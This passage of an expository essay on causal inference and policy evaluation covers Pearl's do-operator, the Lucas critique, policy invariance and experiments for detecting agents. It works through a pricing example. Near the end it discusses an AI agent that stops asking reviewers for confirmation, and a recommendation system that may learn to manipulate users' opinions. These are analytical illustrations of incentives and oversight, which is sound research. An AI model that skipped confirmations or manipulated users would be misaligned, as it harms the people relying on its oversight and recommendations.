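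Pearl regards the narrow scope of the do-calculus as deliberate. He compares it to the Greek geometers' challenge of constructing figures with only a straightedge and compass. The rules assume nothing about the form of the equations, and in 2006 two teams proved them complete, which means that if the rules can't derive an effect from a diagram, no other method can without stronger assumptions. In the schooling example, if the rules can't derive the effect, the economist learns that the $2,000 depends on an assumption besides those in the arrows. Heckman and Pinto are right that the three rules alone don't let her add such an assumption and see what follows, but Pearl's wider framework does.

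The objection about loops also applies to the do-calculus more than to the operator. Pearl notes that Haavelmo's procedure works for variables that determine each other, although some calculations become harder. If we delete the second seller's equation and set that seller's price to $5, the first seller again charges $3.75.

Some of the disagreement is about habits. Huntington-Klein (2022) traces both traditions to the same 1921 work by Sewall Wright and observes that economists who use structural equations typically don't use Pearl's diagrams. Pearl says this is because economists are still scared of graphs.

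In his 2014 article on Haavelmo, Pearl responds to the Lucas critique, which he reads as saying that useful advice requires a correct model and the right question. If a policy I is meant to change X but also changes something else, the analyst should ask about do(I) instead of do(X = x). Pearl calls asking about do(X = x) in this case "query misspecification" and holds whoever asks the question responsible for avoiding it. He also wants the model to include the assumptions about what stays the same, which economists had tried to add from outside through properties such as super-exogeneity. He sees little point in estimating parameters if one must then rely on judgment to decide which of them will stay the same under the policy. On his view, an analyst who overlooks a response has left an arrow out of the diagram.

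### A manufacturer that doubles its price

Pearl's reply to Heckman and Pinto includes an example from his textbook. A manufacturer has let its price follow its costs for years and is now deciding whether to double the price. Pearl says the decision replaces the equation for the price with a constant, exactly as the do-operator does. He doesn't discuss what customers expect, so adding their expectations to the example is a fair test of both sides.

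Suppose the manufacturer's cost per unit averages $5 and changes at random from month to month. It has always charged $5 more than its cost, so the price has averaged $10. Customers can store the product, so they buy more now if they expect a higher price next month:

sales = 100 − 6 × (price now) + 4 × (price expected next month)

Under the old rule, customers always expect $10 next month, because this month's cost reveals nothing about the next. An analyst who looks at past data will therefore find

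sales = 140 − 6 × (price now)

The simpler model has cost, price and sales, connected by arrows in that order. With the price set to $20, it predicts sales of 20. The larger model adds nodes for the pricing rule and the expected price. Arrows run from the rule to both prices, and from both prices to sales. If the manufacturer adopts a lasting price of $20 and customers know it, the larger model predicts sales of 100 − 120 + 80 = 60.

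| | Simpler model | Larger model | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 for one month, then the old rule again | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $20 from now on | 20 | 60 | 60 |

The difference is large enough to reverse the decision. The manufacturer used to earn 80 × $5 = $400 a month. The simpler model predicts a profit of 20 × $15 = $300, so a manufacturer relying on it would reject the change, but the actual profit would be 60 × $15 = $900.

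Heckman and Pinto's method gives the same figures. A hypothetical price of $20 in the simpler model's sales equation again produces sales of 20, because the equation has no variable for expectations. So the operator isn't the source of the error, and replacing it with theirs wouldn't help.

Pearl's reply is correct, but the analyst can't use it to discover that an arrow is missing. As with the engineering students whose normal cost had never changed, past data can't show how far customers look ahead. To add the right arrow, the analyst needs knowledge from outside those data, for example that people can store the product.

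### Stable for which changes?

In 1962, the economist Leonid Hurwicz argued that a relation is structural only relative to a class of changes. The relation "sales = 140 − 6 × price" is structural for changes in cost, because customers' expectations don't depend on this month's cost. It is reduced-form for changes in the pricing rule. The longer equation is structural for both, but a new package that keeps the product fresh longer would probably change the 4, because customers could stock up more. Anyone evaluating a policy therefore has to state which changes the evaluation covers. McKay and Wolf do this by requiring that a policy affect people only through the path those people expect it to follow, and Leeper and Zha do it by limiting their forecasts to modest interventions.

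Heckman and Edward Vytlacil stated such requirements formally in 2007. In simplified notation, let Y(s, i, p) be the outcome for person i who receives treatment s under policy p. Let D(i, p) be the treatment that the person chooses, and B(i, p) the incentives the person faces. For any two policies p and p′ in the class, *policy invariance* requires that

Y(s, i, p) = Y(s, i, p′)

D(i, p) = D(i, p′) whenever B(i, p) = B(i, p′)

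The first condition means that a treatment has the same effect on a person whichever policy led them to take it. A training course would violate this condition if it raised a person's pay by $2,000 a year when 100 people took it but by only $500 when 100,000 did, because employers would then have plenty of trained workers to choose from. The second condition means that people make the same choice when they face the same incentives. It fails if a student turns down a $1,000 scholarship when nobody else gets one but accepts it when the whole class does, because her friends are going too.

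The manufacturer's customers violate the first condition if the treatment is the current price alone. A customer who pays $20 buys more when the policy is to keep charging $20 than when it is to cut the price next month. The condition holds if the treatment includes the expected price as well. Adding a variable can therefore restore invariance, but only if the analyst knows which one to add.

### How the change comes about

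The economist Stephen LeRoy, who objected to Lucas's remedy, has a stricter requirement. He thinks one can speak of the effect of X on Y only if every way of producing the same change in X leads to the same change in Y. The manufacturer's price can reach $20 because a shortage raises costs by $10 for a month, or because the manufacturer announces a lasting increase. Sales are 20 in the first case and 60 in the second, so by LeRoy's standard "the effect of doubling the price" has no single value until one specifies how it doubles. If the expected price is held fixed, the effect of the current price is well defined, and each extra dollar reduces sales by 6.

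Pearl would still call the 20 an effect of the price. His 2019 paper on the meaning of do(x) treats the operator as an ideal intervention without side effects. In his example, two diets may lower cholesterol equally but lengthen life by different amounts because they also affect the body in other ways. The do-operator isolates the part of the benefit that works through cholesterol. If a diet helps more than this part accounts for, much of its benefit must come from side effects. Similarly, the 40 extra sales under a lasting price of $20 come from what customers expect, not from the price they pay today.

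The two standards suit different purposes. LeRoy's keeps a decision-maker from applying an estimate from one kind of change to another. For example, a manufacturer that used the ideal effect as a forecast would turn down a profitable price increase. Pearl's standard lets a researcher study one link and use the result in many larger calculations.

### Who decides, and what the policy adds

Even with the right variables, an analyst may have the wrong equations if the policy changes who makes the decisions. In 2009, Halbert White and Karim Chalak published *settable systems*, a framework for such cases that they designed for agents that optimize and learn. They objected that causal models become unclear when equations have several solutions or none, as can happen with players who respond to each other. Kenton and colleagues explain that the framework labels each variable as either a response,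 which its own equation determines, or a setting, which someone imposes from outside.

In White and Chalak's framework, the equation for a response also depends on which variables the same agent chooses together. Suppose a regulator sets the price of the second product, p′, at $5. An independent seller of the first product charges $3.75. A company that owns both charges $5 for the first, because customers who leave one product often buy the other. Demand is the same in both cases, but the equation for the first price changes from (10 + p′)/4 to (10 + 2p′)/4. An analyst therefore can't predict the effects of a merger by setting a price in the old equations.

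The framework can represent learning as a series of dated steps, so this month's estimate depends on last month's data and there is no loop. Causal games handle some of the same problems, but they describe how players choose after taking a change into account and leave out the steps by which the players learn of it.

A policy may also create new relations. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls an intervention *structure-altering* if it changes the causal relations among the variables the analyst is studying, beyond cutting the arrows into the variable it sets. Suppose the price of $20 attracts a competitor. The manufacturer's sales will then depend on the competitor's price, which neither model included because there was no competitor. Estimating the old equations more carefully would not have revealed this dependence. If the newcomer takes 34 or more of the 60 monthly sales, the manufacturer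 earns less than the original $400.

### When to stop adding layers

The larger model also assumes that customers believe the announced price. Suppose they believe only a share k of the increase, so they expect a price of 10 + 10k next month. Monthly sales are then 20 + 40k, and profit in dollars is 300 + 600k. The larger model assumed k = 1, but k probably depends on whether the manufacturer has kept its past promises, so an analyst might add a node for its reputation. Whether the manufacturer keeps its promises may depend on how much it values its reputation, which could lead to another node.

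A critic could object that the reply about missing arrows only explains failures after they happen. Whenever a forecast fails, Pearl's supporters can correctly say that the model lacked an arrow, but that does little to help anyone judge whether a model is complete before using it.

The analyst doesn't always need a complete model, though. Doubling the price is profitable if 300 + 600k exceeds 400, which means k must be above 1/6. If the manufacturer is confident that customers will believe at least a sixth of the increase, it can leave out the causes of k, but it still has to consider the competitor separately. The bounded sensitivity that guarantees retraining will settle is a limit of the same kind. Such limits don't help when the decision is close. If doubling the price were profitable only for k above 0.9, the manufacturer would need to know much more about its reputation.

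### Experiments that look for a response

An experiment can reveal some missing arrows. Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximize profit will change them if its customers become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock blocking a pipe doesn't change when someone widens the pipe. Their procedure uses this difference to identify which parts of a system are making decisions, and why.

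The method starts with a list of variables, each with a mechanism that the experimenter can measure and change. To test whether one variable or mechanism affects another, the experimenter changes the first, holds fixed everything except the second, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second changes. For example, the experimenter could switch the AI agent that updates customer records from always asking for confirmation to never asking, hold fixed everything except the reviewers' rule for checking tasks, and wait. If the reviewers start checking more tasks, the experimenter draws an arrow from the agent's policy to the reviewers' rule.

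Next, the experimenter cuts causal links to find out why the reviewers respond. Suppose the company tells them that nobody will act on their findings anymore. Reviewers who check to prevent errors then have no reason to react to the agent's habits. A script that increases checks when skipped confirmations become common would keep doing so. The script's response matters just as much for a forecast, but the script has no purpose, so one can't predict its behavior in a new situation by asking what it is trying to achieve.

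The reviewers may object to errors in themselves, or only because errors lead to complaints. The company can test this by cutting another link, so that errors no longer cause complaints. If the reviewers then stop reacting to changes in the error rate, they cared about the complaints.

The procedure can find responses that an ordinary diagram does not show. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system that is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not for actual clicks. An earlier analysis had concluded that this system would have no incentive to manipulate users' opinions. But if the developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people. If the developers predict clicks in some other way, this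 path may not exist. The ordinary diagram is the same in both cases, and only the arrows between mechanisms differ.

### What the experiments would miss

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions. Agents must know about each change, respond to it optimally, and not switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way, and must wait until learning has finished, which strictly speaking takes infinitely many rounds. Few companies could meet even a loose version of these conditions with their customers or rivals.

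Kenton and colleagues also assume that agents don't choose a policy for its influence on people who know about it, which rules out some of the agents that matter most here. Suppose a host cooks well only because guests bring better wine when they know she cooks well. They choose the wine before they taste the meal, so tonight's cooking has no effect on tonight's wine. Her only reason to cook well is how guests respond to her policy. In a case with the same structure, Kenton and colleagues' procedure misclassifies the agent's decision as a chance event. They leave the question of which agents learn to use such influence to future work.

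*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result can depend on how the experimenter draws the diagram. In the example of the mouse looking for cheese, the procedure finds an agent if the diagram includes mechanisms and none if it doesn't, although both diagrams describe essentially the same situation. The paper proposes measuring how goal-directed a system is, which avoids a strict division between agents and everything else.

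A more practical problem is that some modelers adapt slowly. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat won't adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a trained AI system usually has a fixed policy, but training it in a different environment would produce a different policy. A company that tests how a rival's pricing software reacts could therefore find no response, then see the software behave very differently after the rival retrains it.

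People can also be slow to respond to a change in the agent's behavior. Suppose the reviewers have a 10% chance each week of noticing that the agent has stopped asking. The chance that they have noticed is only 34% after four weeks, so a four-week test will usually find no response. After 20 weeks it is 88%. Before concluding that the modelers don't respond, an experimenter has to know how long they normally take.

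If modelers respond only to announced changes, a longer test may not help. The manufacturer could raise its price to $20 without saying how long the increase will last. Customers who assume that the old rule still applies would buy 20 units a month until they stopped believing it. An announced trial raises a different problem, because customers know when it will end. In a one-month trial, they expect the price to return to $10, so they again buy 20 units. In a three-month trial, they buy 60 units in each of the first two months and 20 in the last, when they prefer to wait for the old price. The first two months give the right forecast only because these customers look one month ahead. If they could store the product for a year, they would put off purchases throughout the trial, and the manufacturer would underestimate how much it could sell at a lasting price of $20.
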